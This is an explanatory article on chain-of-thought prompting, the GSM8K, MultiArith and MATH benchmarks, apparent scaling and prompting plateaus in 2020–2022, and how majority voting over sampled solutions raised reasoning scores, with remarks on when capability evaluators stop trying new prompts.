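# Chain-of-thought prompting and the sudden gains in reasoning scores that followed an apparent plateau

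## Prompts, reasoning benchmarks and two kinds of plateau

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. In 2020 and 2021 even the largest language models did badly on arithmetic problems that take several steps, and neither bigger models nor more examples in the prompt seemed to help much. In 2022 researchers put worked examples in the prompt, took majority votes over many solutions, or added the sentence "Let's think step by step", and some scores rose several-fold without any retraining. How much of each rise came from the prompt, and whether anyone could have predicted it, matters to people who test models for dangerous abilities, because they have to decide when to stop trying new prompts after repeated failures.

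### What a model does with a prompt

A language model takes text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, a program picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. The prompt is the starting text. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this process as generating a text sequence conditional on a prefix. Question answering is a special case. If the prefix is an arithmetic problem followed by "A:", a likely continuation is an answer.

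Before 2020, engineers usually got such a model to do a new task by fine-tuning it, which means adjusting its parameters (the numbers set during training) on thousands of solved examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, left the parameters unchanged and specified the task in the prompt. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains solved examples, called exemplars, before the question. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100, which was how many would fit in the 2,048 tokens their model could take in at once. Zero-shot prompting has no exemplars, only the question and perhaps an instruction.

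Standard prompting means asking for the answer directly, with or without exemplars, and a chain of thought is whatever reasoning the model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a problem about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. A standard exemplar gives the question and the answer, 11, while a chain-of-thought exemplar also shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model is then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answered 27 after the standard exemplar, but after the one with steps it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

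The program that runs the model also needs a rule for picking tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output on every run. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws less probable tokens. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, and a temperature of 0.7 changes them to roughly 69%, 26% and 5%. As the temperature approaches 0, the first token's probability approaches 100%, so sampling becomes greedy decoding.

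The best decoding rule depends on how many guesses the model gets. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used temperature 0 when they allowed one guess per problem and 0.7 when they allowed a hundred, because temperature 0 would have produced the same guess each time. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, the paper behind "Let's think step by step", used greedy decoding, so their zero-shot scores are repeatable as long as the model stays the same.

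### The benchmarks and how they are scored

Three collections of mathematics problems recur in this history.

GSM8K is the most frequently quoted of these benchmarks. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to write about 8,500 grade-school word problems, each taking between two and eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. That makes 8 dozen, or 96 cookies, so each person gets 6. The authors think a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem, and they estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors. Later papers generally report scores on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems.

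MultiArith, which Subhro Roy and Dan Roth published in 2015, has 600 problems. In a typical one, Adam buys 2 boxes of chocolate candy and 5 boxes of caramel candy, with 4 pieces in each box, and the task is to find the total number of pieces (28). The problems average about 32 words, compared with 47 for GSM8K, and tend to need fewer steps.

MATH is much harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. In one of the easier problems, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must find how many different pairs he could choose. Two yellows make one pair, and choosing two of the four colours gives six more, so the answer is 7. The researchers also gave six university students 20 problems each, with an hour and no calculator.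 A student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

All three benchmarks use exact match on the final answer and give no credit for the steps. Scoring is therefore inexpensive and automatic, but a program still has to find the answer in the model's text and decide whether it matches the reference. For MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues had solutions put the final answer in a marked box, and their scoring code ignores spaces, accepts answers with or without units, and treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. For the arithmetic sets, Kojima and colleagues took the first number in the answer text, so they scored "probably 375 and 376" as 375.

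Exact match can deny credit to a model that reaches the right number but states it where the program does not look, and give full credit to one that reasons badly and lands on the right number. Wei and colleagues found an example of the second error in a problem about how many of 36 penguins are left sunbathing after a third go swimming and another third go into a cave to eat. The model worked out that each group had 12 penguins and gave the correct answer, 12, without subtracting the two groups from 36.

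### Several models under one name

The early results come from a few OpenAI and Google models. Model sizes are parameter counts, in millions (M) or billions (B).

| Model | Company | Date | Size | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (original GPT-3) | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175B | Trained to predict the next token of general text |
| text-davinci-001 | OpenAI | January 2022 | Not officially given | GPT-3 with further training to follow instructions |
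| text-davinci-002 | OpenAI | March 2022 | Not disclosed | Later instruction-following model, with newer data |
| Codex (code-davinci-002) | OpenAI | March 2022; first Codex models 2021 | Not disclosed | Trained heavily on computer code |
| LaMDA | Google | January 2022 (paper) | 422M to 137B | Built for dialogue |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 (paper) | 8B, 62B and 540B | General text model |

The name "GPT-3" can refer to several models. Brown and colleagues used it for a model with 175 billion parameters, and also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million. OpenAI later sold access to four of the eight sizes under the names ada, babbage, curie and davinci. The models whose names begin with "text" came later and were trained differently. According to Kojima and colleagues, text-davinci-001 was trained on data up to October 2019 and text-davinci-002 on data up to June 2021,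 and OpenAI had given no official sizes for either.

Papers from 2022 nevertheless call these models GPT-3. Wei and colleagues' scores for "GPT-3 175B" come from text-davinci-002, which they say "presumably" has 175 billion parameters. OpenAI moved that model to a separate family, GPT-3.5, in November 2022. Anyone who compares a GPT-3 score from 2020 with one from 2022 may well be comparing two models as well as two prompts, and can't tell from the scores alone which difference caused the gap.

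### Scale plateau and effort plateau

In 2020, Brown and colleagues found that performance on most of the tasks they tried improved fairly smoothly with model size, and improved faster when the prompt included exemplars. Multi-step arithmetic looked like an exception.

Wei and colleagues tested all five sizes of LaMDA on the MultiArith problems with standard few-shot prompts. From the smallest model to the largest, the scores were 5.8%, 5.8%, 5.2%, 8.7% and 7.6%. The largest model has more than 300 times as many parameters as the smallest, but it scored less than two points higher. This is a scale plateau, where scores stay flat or nearly flat as models get larger when the prompting method stays the same.

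A scale plateau holds only for the model sizes that researchers have tested. On the same problems and with the same kind of prompt, PaLM scored 4.2% at 8 billion parameters and 7.3% at 62 billion, and a researcher who stopped there would have seen another plateau. At 540 billion parameters, it scored 42.2% with no change of prompt.

In an effort plateau, by contrast, the model is fixed and scores stay flat as people make more attempts to prompt it better. Kojima and colleagues give a small example with text-davinci-002. On MultiArith, the model scored 17.7% with no exemplars and 33.7% with two standard exemplars. Eight exemplars gave 33.8%, a gain of one question on a 600-problem test. On GSM8K, two and eight exemplars both gave 15.6%. Wei and colleagues also found no significant gain in preliminary experiments when they went from 8 standard exemplars to 16.

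The two plateaus, one in model size and the other in the number of exemplars, need not occur together. On MultiArith, Wei and colleagues report a score of 4.5% for OpenAI's text-curie-001 and 33.8% for the larger text-davinci-002. Scores therefore rose steeply with model size, although this is not a clean test of size because the two models also differ in their training data. Yet adding more exemplars stopped improving text-davinci-002's score, which stayed at about 34%.

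Accounts of 2022 usually describe a scale plateau, in which reasoning scores improve little as models grow. Wei and colleagues motivate their method by noting that standard few-shot prompting often produces this pattern, and Kojima and colleagues describe the curve without chains of thought as "mostly flat". This view came naturally to researchers because they had whole families of models to compare. An evaluator testing one model to a deadline has no such curve. She has a list of prompts and their scores, and must judge whether it is worth trying more prompts.

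### Elicitation and the patience rule

Elicitation means getting a fixed model to perform as well as it can. Much of it is prompt engineering, which *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) describes as a loop of running the model on a set of questions, measuring how well it did, and changing the prompt. The loop has no built-in rule for when to stop. Elicitation also includes choices beyond the wording of the prompt, such as how many solutions to sample and how to combine them.

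This hardly matters for ordinary uses. A company that wants a model to sort its mail can stop trying new prompts once the results are good enough. A safety evaluator has a harder job because she wants to know whether the model could do something harmful, such as break into a computer network, and the people who might misuse it after release will have more time and may think of prompts she did not. She needs to know the score the model could reach with good prompting, but the best score she has obtained is at most a lower bound on it. On a small test, even that score can slightly overstate the model's ability, since the best of many prompts is partly the luckiest. One success is enough to show that the model has an ability, but failures are much weaker evidence that it doesn't, and an evaluator who treats them as proof may help clear a model that should have been held back.

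Still, she has to stop somewhere. A patience rule ends elicitation after a set number of attempts in a row without a set gain. Machine-learning engineers use the same device, with the same name, to decide when to stop training a model. Take a rule that stops after five prompts in a row that each gain less than one point over the best score so far, and suppose that successive prompts score as follows (the numbers are invented):

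| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 18.0 | 34.0 | 34.1 | 33.5 | 34.4 | 33.9 | 34.6 |
| Gain over best so far | – | 16.0 | 0.1 | none | 0.3 | none | 0.2 |

The second prompt clearly raises the score. None of the next five raises it by another full percentage point, so the evaluator stops after the seventh and reports 34.6%.

Both settings of the rule need to be justified. One point is six questions on MultiArith and about thirteen on GSM8K, so a much smaller threshold would mostly measure chance variation. A larger threshold would miss more gradual improvement. Even this rule would stop despite five successive gains of 0.9 points, which add up to 4.5 points.

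The more important assumption is that the prompts already tried are a fair guide to those not yet tried. If all five failures varied the number of standard exemplars, they are good evidence that a sixth number will not help either, but very poor evidence about a different kind of prompt. This is easy to overlook when only the number of failures is recorded. In preliminary work, Wei and colleagues wanted a chain-of-thought prompt that would get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two co-authors tried their best and could not write one that worked, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

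## Why reasoning scores looked stuck in 2020 and 2021, and the early signs that they were not

### The evidence for a plateau

GPT-3's first arithmetic results were weak, but they did not look like a plateau. Brown and colleagues wrote ten sets of arithmetic questions in plain English and tried all eight sizes of the model on them. With examples in the prompt, the largest model got every two-digit addition right and 80.2% of three-digit additions, but only 25.5% with four digits and 9.3% with five. It correctly answered 29.2% of two-digit multiplications and 21.3% of questions that combine two operations on single digits, such as 6 + (4 × 8).

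Size clearly mattered. The next-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and less than 10% of everything else. Anyone who saw only these figures would probably have expected a bigger model to do better on longer sums.

The pessimism came mostly from problems that need more than calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues trained four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's model before GPT-3, on 23 gigabytes of mathematics exercises and then on MATH itself. When tested on MATH, the models scored 5.4%, 6.2%, 6.4% and 6.9%, in order of size from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters. The original GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and eight exemplars but no such training, scored 5.2%, below the smallest GPT-2. Assuming a log-linear trend, the researchers estimated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%.

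A log-linear trend adds the same number of points each time the parameter count grows tenfold. From the smallest GPT-2 to the largest, the score rose by 1.5 points, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining the 33 points between 6.9% and 40% would take roughly 26 more tenfold increases. Starting from the largest GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters, that would mean a model with about 10³⁵ parameters, more than 10²³ times the size of GPT-3.

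The estimate is extremely sensitive to small changes in the scores. MATH has 5,000 test problems. If the largest GPT-2 had solved 25 more of them, it would have scored 7.4%, and the same calculation would give about 10²⁸ parameters, several million times fewer. Nobody could build a model of either size, though, so the practical conclusion would have been the same. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that if the trend continued, progress on MATH would need new algorithms.

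Cobbe and colleagues made a similar calculation for GSM8K in October 2021. They fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-3 on the benchmark's 7,500 training problems, took one solution per test problem at temperature 0, and extrapolated from the scores. They estimated that reaching 80% would require 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has. They thought the 175-billion-parameter model would need at least a hundred times as many training problems to reach the same score. They called the extrapolation naive but used it to argue for a different method. They trained a second model, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution was correct, then sampled 100 solutions per problem and returned the one the verifier rated highest. This raised scores about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

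The broadest evidence came from Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) compared it with smaller models in the same family on a large collection of tasks. Scale helped most with reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognising toxic language, and much less with mathematical and logical reasoning. The researchers thought scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs on some tasks of this kind.

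The scores that Wei and colleagues later published for standard few-shot prompting put much of this in one place:

| Model | Parameters | GSM8K (%) | MultiArith (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420M | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| LaMDA | 2B | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| LaMDA | 8B | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| LaMDA | 68B | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| LaMDA | 137B | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| PaLM | 8B | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| PaLM | 62B | 9.6 | 7.3 |
| PaLM | 540B | 17.9 | 42.2 |

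LaMDA gained about 1.6 points on GSM8K for each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, the largest LaMDA would need 47 more tenfold increases to reach 80%. PaLM gained about 5 points per tenfold increase between its two smaller sizes and almost 9 between its two larger ones. At the faster rate, it would need only seven more tenfold increases to reach 80%. Both estimates use the same benchmark and prompting method, so the trend in one model family poorly predicted the trend in another.

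Google published PaLM only in April 2022, so researchers writing in 2021 could not have known that its MultiArith score rose sharply at the largest model size.

Most of these scores come from models that had to answer immediately. For GPT-2, Hendrycks and colleagues ended each prompt with the words "Final Answer:". For GPT-3, they left the worked solutions out of the eight exemplars for lack of space and limited the output to 20 tokens, which is enough for an answer but hardly for a derivation. The models that Cobbe and colleagues tested, however, wrote a full solution before each answer, and the projection to 10¹⁶ parameters is for models that did so. The demand for bare answers therefore doesn't explain all of the pessimism of 2021.

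### More exemplars of the same kind

There is less evidence for an effort plateau, and researchers gathered most of it afterwards. Kojima and colleagues found that using eight standard exemplars instead of two made almost no difference, but they reported this in May 2022, and the model they tested only came out that year.

Brown and colleagues' 2020 results show a milder version of this pattern. On two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 scored 19.8% with no exemplars, 27.4% with one, and 29.2% with many, so most of the benefit came from the first exemplar. On two-operation questions, the scores in the same three settings were 9.8%, 14.3%, and 21.3%, so extra exemplars continued to help.

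In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) offered a reason why adding more exemplars should help less and less. They argued that exemplars often don't teach GPT-3 anything, because it has already learned the task in training, and that they mainly indicate which of its many tasks the user wants. On this view, once a couple of exemplars have shown that the task is a word problem with a numerical answer, six more add almost no information.

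Their evidence came from translation between French and English, scored with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation overlaps with a human one. OpenAI's Curie model scored 27.9 with ten exemplars in the style of the GPT-3 paper, and 33.3 with no exemplars, just the names of the two languages followed by colons. Adding one exemplar to this simpler prompt lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model continued the example as if it were the start of a story. The simple prompt did slightly worse than the ten exemplars on the smaller Babbage model (23.5 against 25.1), and the test did not cover arithmetic. But it showed that a published score could be well below what a model could achieve with a trivially different prompt.

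### Written steps as training data

Researchers had known for years that written steps could help a model learn mathematics. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with explanations in ordinary language. They trained a model to write out the explanation before its answer, reasoning that a long calculation is very hard to learn from questions and answers alone, and that an explanation breaks it into small steps. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* describes the prompting methods of 2021 and 2022 as combining this older work with the few-shot prompts of the GPT-3 paper. Cobbe and colleagues objected that many questions in the 2017 dataset followed the same templates and that nobody had properly checked the explanations, which was part of their reason for building GSM8K.

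A short remark in the GSM8K paper gives the clearest early measurement of how much written steps help. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on full written solutions, it solved 20.6% of the test problems. When they fine-tuned the same model to give the final answer directly, it solved 5.2%. The problems and answers were also the same, so the written steps accounted for about three-quarters of the higher score.

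Part of this difference may be due to a calculator. The written solutions had special marks around each calculation, and whenever the model produced such a mark, a program computed the result. A model that gives only a final answer has no calculations to mark, so it presumably got no such help. The comparison therefore measures how much writing steps helps with a calculator, which may be more than it helps without one.

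Hendrycks and colleagues had found the opposite seven months earlier. They had trained their largest GPT-2 on both bare answers and full solutions, so it could produce either. It scored 6.9% when it answered directly and 5.3% when it wrote a solution first. They suspected that a mistake early in the solution throws off everything the model writes after it.

A simple calculation helps reconcile the two results. *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern's web page on the history of the technique, treats a problem as a chain of n steps, each of which the model gets right with probability P. If one wrong step spoils the rest, the chance of a correct answer is P to the power n. With five steps, a model that is right 50% of the time at each step solves about 3% of problems, one at 90% solves about 59%, and one at 99% solves about 95%. Writing steps down can help by replacing one hard step with several easier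 ones, each with a higher P, but a weak model makes so many mistakes that it still rarely reaches the correct answer.

This fits the sizes of the models and the difficulty of the problems. A GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters was working on competition mathematics, while a model four times as large was working on grade-school problems with a calculator. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave a GPT-2 with 0.7 billion parameters the correct solution to each problem with only the final answer removed, it got about 40% right. Not every answer can be copied from the text before it, but a better prompt probably wouldn't fix a model that fails this often when given nearly the whole solution.

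Hendrycks and colleagues expected that models might still benefit from such "scratch space" once their writing became more reliable. The prediction was fairly accurate, but it included no date or model size and took up a few lines in a paper whose main message was that MATH was out of reach.

Two more papers in 2021 also suggested that reasoning scores were not stuck. One of them, *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration* (Recchia, 2021), used a task from a DeepMind dataset in which the model must find the remainder when one number is divided by another. Earlier researchers had trained a model on 2 million examples of this task, and it scored less than 40%. Recchia fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a freely available model, on demonstrations of the division worked out in longhand, and found that a relatively small number of them was enough to teach it the procedure.

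In November 2021 Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, in *Show Your Work*, trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering. For addition, the model worked through the digits from right to left and wrote down each carry. Most of their experiments involved fine-tuning, but for evaluating polynomials they also tried putting exemplars in the prompt with no training. Accuracy was 8.8% when the exemplars gave only answers and 20.1% when they included a scratchpad. This was few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, though not yet under that name, two months before Wei and colleagues' paper. Because the task was a synthetic algebra exercise, people who followed scores on word problems had little reason to notice the result.

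### What GPT-3's first users found

Other people had found a similar method that required no training. In the summer of 2020, OpenAI gave only a limited number of users access to GPT-3, but many more could use a version of it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which the model wrote the story. Gwern dates the discovery to July 2020, when early users of both services noticed that GPT-3 failed at most simple multiplication problems but could solve some of them if they set up a conversation with a fictional character who worked through the problem step by step. In one well-known case, the character was Holo, a wolf-girl from a Japanese novel series.

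Reynolds and McDonell credit posts by two people from that year. A Twitter user called KaryoKleptid used dialogue in AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to split problems into steps, and in one case to find an answer by checking candidates one after another. Zachary Robertson's post describes the method more fully.

Robertson (2020), in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by recursion, treating the sum as the first number plus the sum of the rest. He first asked it how to do this in two steps. Its explanation was wrong because it started with an empty list and then took an item out of it. Robertson asked how anyone could select an item from an empty list. GPT-3's reply was that this was indeed impossible and would crash the program. He asked for another attempt, which was better. He then ran two copies of the model, one to return the first number in the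 list and the other to keep a running total. The results were correct for small sums but often wrong for large ones.

It isn't clear how much of this success was due to the model, since Robertson had noticed the error and asked the question that exposed it. One commenter worried that the most popular demonstrations would be ones where a person had done much of the work in the prompt without readers noticing. Another tried to repeat the experiment by pasting Robertson's opening question into a new game, but got a muddled reply that recommended a function called "recursive_sum()".

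Robertson answered that the commenter had probably given up too quickly, since the method depended on replying to bad answers and supplying more information. He had also struggled to find prompts that worked, and had nearly quit several times. A rule to stop after a few tries without improvement would have ended his experiment before it produced anything.

The failed attempt may also have had a more mundane cause. Gwern's web page of GPT-3 experiments, which he began in June 2020, lists ways in which AI Dungeon differed from the original model. The company had trained it further on adventure stories, hid parts of the prompt from the player, and used the older GPT-2 for the first reply to any custom prompt to prevent free access to GPT-3. If AI Dungeon already used GPT-2 this way when the commenter tried it, the muddled reply came from GPT-2.

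The same confusion affected better-known tests. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two critics of language models, used AI Dungeon to look for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong. According to Gwern, Douglas Summers-Stay later tried the questions that AI Dungeon had failed on GPT-3 itself, and it solved half of them.

Such cases are the basis for a slogan on the same page, "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". When GPT-3 fails, the prompt or the sampling settings may be at fault, and Gwern had often found that a better prompt fixed failures other people had reported. He compares a single bad score to a low IQ score from a child who dislikes the psychologist giving the test.

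Taken literally, the slogan would make it impossible to conclude that a model can't do something, since there is always another prompt to try. In practice, Gwern first checks for four common causes of failure: too little room in the prompt, a badly written prompt, random sampling that picks a wrong token, and the way GPT-3 divides text into tokens, which can split numbers in awkward places. He reports that arithmetic improved greatly when users put commas in long numbers. He considers that language models may be unable to do the task only after ruling out these causes, which is a kind of stopping rule that doesn't depend on the number of attempts.

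He also suggests looking at more than right and wrong answers. When he tested GPT-3 on parity (whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones), the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers stayed almost exactly equal however many examples he added. This is better evidence of a real failure than a low score, because a model that was slowly learning the pattern should have begun to favour the right answer before it got many questions right. However, this evidence only applies to prompts of that kind.

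A researcher at the company that made AI Dungeon got a similar result on a type of problem where OpenAI had found GPT-3 no better than chance. When the researcher added a step in which the model first rephrased the input, the results rose above chance. The company's account, *How We Accidentally Gave our Bots Their Personalities*, suggests that the model already had the information but could use it more easily after writing it down.

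### "Splitting it into steps"

In February 2021 Reynolds and McDonell tried to turn these discoveries into a general method. They explained that written steps help because a language model produces each token in one pass through its layers, with a fixed amount of calculation. If the first token of the reply has to be the answer, the model must do all of the reasoning in a single pass. Written steps give it more passes, and each pass can use the text already written, much as a person taking a test can use scratch paper.

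Earlier users had guided GPT-3 by hand, one reply at a time. Reynolds and McDonell thought this was often unnecessary, because GPT-3 had already learned many procedures for solving problems and needed only a signal to use one. Their most general signal was the sentence "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." It needs no examples and applies to almost any question. It differs only in wording from the instruction that Kojima and colleagues tested 15 months later.

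The paper prints a few unimpressive outputs from the original GPT-3 at temperature 0. One question asks for f(f(3)), where f(x) is x times x. The answer is f(9), or 81. After the instruction, GPT-3 correctly wrote that f(3) is 9 but gave 27 as the answer. Another question asks which pair of words has the same relationship as "braggart" and "modesty". The model listed four sensible steps for choosing a pair, but the printed example ends before it chooses one.

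These examples show that the instruction changed how GPT-3 replied, but they don't show that it made the replies more accurate. Reynolds and McDonell reported no comparison of reasoning scores with and without the instruction. They described the paper as exploratory, and time and money had limited even their translation test to a single task. A reader in early 2021 could have found the idea interesting and still doubted that it worked. It may not have worked very well on the original GPT-3, and the evidence from 2021 is not enough to tell whether it did.

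### Why benchmarks kept asking for bare answers

Written steps are harder to score automatically than direct answers. With standard prompting, the answer is the first thing after "A:". A model that reasons first may stop at any length, state its answer in an unexpected form, or drift off the question and never answer it. Reynolds and McDonell proposed a workaround in which a program would calculate, after every token, how likely the model was to continue with "Thus, the correct answer is". When that probability peaked, the program would insert the phrase and the model would complete it. This could work, but it takes far more effort than reading the first number in the output. The dialogues of 2020 were even harder to use, because a person had to write a suitable reply to each of the model's mistakes, and no one could do that for more than a thousand test problems or in the same way for every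 model.

Researchers also had many tasks to get through, and Gwern said they did not have time to fix benchmark scores one by one. He thought that GPT-3 could beat its published scores on many tasks with prompts written for each, and gave the example of a test of word meanings on which it had scored below chance but could get more than 70%. Researchers also had a good reason to keep prompts plain. Most benchmark papers were meant to compare models, and a comparison is easier to interpret when every model gets the same kind of prompt. The prompt doesn't have to bring out the best in any model, as long as it holds them all back equally. But step-by-step prompts help large models much more than small ones, so asking every model for just the answer distorted comparisons between models of different sizes.

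Eight competition problems with full solutions would also have used up much of GPT-3's limited prompt space. Leaving out the solutions was reasonable for Hendrycks and colleagues, particularly as written solutions had made the answers worse in their own experiment with GPT-2. That experiment was easy to run because GPT-2 was small and they controlled it. But if the effect of written solutions depends on model size, the models that were easiest to experiment on were the least likely to show a benefit.

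Ling and colleagues, Cobbe and colleagues and Recchia all got favourable results by training their models on written steps. The natural lesson was that good explanations make good training data, which was a reason to collect more solutions, as OpenAI did for GSM8K. It was less obvious from these results that a model with no such training might already be able to reason in writing if prompted to. GPT-3's early users had grounds for thinking so, but their evidence consisted of selected conversations on forums and Twitter, often from a modified model, with no count of failed attempts.

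Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, notes that the GPT-3 paper appeared 19 months before the chain-of-thought paper, and concludes that people learned how capable a public model was only a year and a half after its release. He therefore doubts that anyone can reliably measure what a model can do before releasing it. The evidence supports him only in part. Some users had seen the effect by July 2020, within about two months of the GPT-3 paper, and the GPT scores that Wei and colleagues reported came from text-davinci-002, a later model with different training. Still, it is fair to say that for a year and a half no one published a benchmark score for GPT-3 on word problems with written steps in the exemplars, although the model was available, the MultiArith problems dated from 2015, and the idea was already circulating.

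## Majority votes over sampled solutions, March 2022

In January 2022 Wei and colleagues reported that exemplars with written steps greatly raised large models' scores on word problems. They used greedy decoding, with one solution per problem. Two months later, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, kept the same exemplars and changed the decoding. They had the model write 40 solutions to each problem and took whichever answer came up most often. On GSM8K this lifted PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, with no change to the prompt or the model. (The figures here come from a later version of the paper, which covers some models and prompts that appeared after March.)

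### How the vote works

The method, self-consistency, starts from an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. A program samples m solutions at a temperature above zero, so that they differ, and extracts the final answer from each. For arithmetic, that is the first number after the words "The answer is". The program then returns the most frequent answer. If the extracted answers are a₁ to aₘ, the result is

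arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if the i-th answer is a, and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the votes for a candidate answer, and "arg max" means the candidate with the highest count. Only the final answers matter, so two solutions that reach 25 by different routes are two votes for 25.

In one GSM8K problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The task is to find how far he rides between the stops. PaLM's greedy solution left out the second stop, subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled solution subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got the correct answer, 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25.

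Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct solutions agree with one another more than incorrect ones do. Every correct way of solving Henry's problem gives 25, but different mistakes can give different answers. A solver who forgets a stop might get 40 or 45, and one who makes a subtraction error might get almost anything. The wrong votes therefore tend to split, so the right answer can win with well under half the votes. Voting fails if one mistake is so tempting that most solutions contain it.

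The probability that a model gives a certain answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains of thought that end in it. There are too many chains to list, so the vote estimates these sums from a sample. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes self-consistency as a Monte Carlo estimator, a method that uses random draws to estimate a sum that is impractical to compute directly. Greedy decoding follows a single chain, regardless of how many others lead to different answers.

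Voting would have done little for the direct answers of 2020 and 2021. When a model must answer immediately with a single token, greedy decoding already picks its most probable answer, and a vote over many samples would select the same token using much more computation. The two methods can differ substantially only when many different chains of reasoning lead to each answer.

### Three votes can help or hurt

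Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem with probability 0.4, and each of six wrong answers with probability 0.1. With three samples, the right answer wins outright if it appears at least twice, which has probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352. It appears once, alongside two different wrong answers, with probability 3 × 0.4 × 0.6² × 5/6 = 0.36. A random tie-break then picks it a third of the time, which adds 0.12. Voting therefore raises accuracy from 0.40 to about 0.47.

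Now suppose the right answer has probability 0.3 and a single wrong answer has the other 0.7. With only two possible answers, three votes cannot tie, so the right one must appear at least twice to win. The probability of that is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 0.22, so voting is less accurate here than taking a single sample.

More samples push both results further in the same direction:

| Chance of a correct result | 1 sample | 3 samples | 5 samples | Limit with many samples |
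|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors (0.4 against six at 0.1) | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 1 |
| One dominant error (0.3 against 0.7) | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0 |

With a single sample, the model is only slightly more likely to solve the problem with scattered errors than the other problem. With a majority vote over enough samples, it almost always solves the first and almost never solves the second.

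### What 40 samples did for the models of 2022

Wang and colleagues tested five models: UL2, an open Google model with 20 billion parameters; LaMDA; PaLM; and two versions of Codex, which the paper lists under GPT-3. They sampled 40 solutions per problem at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 and repeated the procedure ten times. The standard deviation between runs was at most half a point, so chance had little effect on the averages.

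| Model | GSM8K, greedy (%) | GSM8K, vote (%) | MultiArith, greedy (%) | MultiArith, vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 4.1 | 7.3 | 10.7 | 15.0 |
| LaMDA 137B | 17.1 | 27.7 | 51.8 | 75.7 |
| code-davinci-001 | 14.6 | 23.4 | 59.5 | 82.7 |
| PaLM 540B | 56.5 | 74.4 | 94.7 | 99.3 |
| code-davinci-002 | 60.1 | 78.0 | 96.2 | 100.0 |

The researchers stress that gains grow with scale, and the weakest model did gain the fewest percentage points on GSM8K. In relative terms the order is nearly reversed, with UL2's score rising by more than three-quarters and PaLM's by less than a third. Voting clearly removes a larger share of errors from stronger models. It can't do much for a model that rarely finds the right answer, and it removed 3% of UL2's errors on GSM8K, compared with about 41% of PaLM's.

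Cobbe and colleagues had already sampled many solutions to each problem, reaching 55% on GSM8K by letting a trained verifier choose among them. PaLM passed that score with a majority vote, which needed no training data. PaLM was also a much stronger model, so this is not a fair test of voting against a trained verifier.

Voting over sampled solutions also raised scores far more than rewording the prompt did. Wang and colleagues wrote three sets of chain-of-thought exemplars for GSM8K, and PaLM scored 56.5%, 54.6% and 54.0% with them under greedy decoding. A majority vote over one greedy answer from each of 40 different sets of exemplars scored 58.9%, while a vote over 40 samples from a single prompt scored 74.4%. Someone who had used 40 runs to try rewritten exemplars could easily have thought the model was near its limit.

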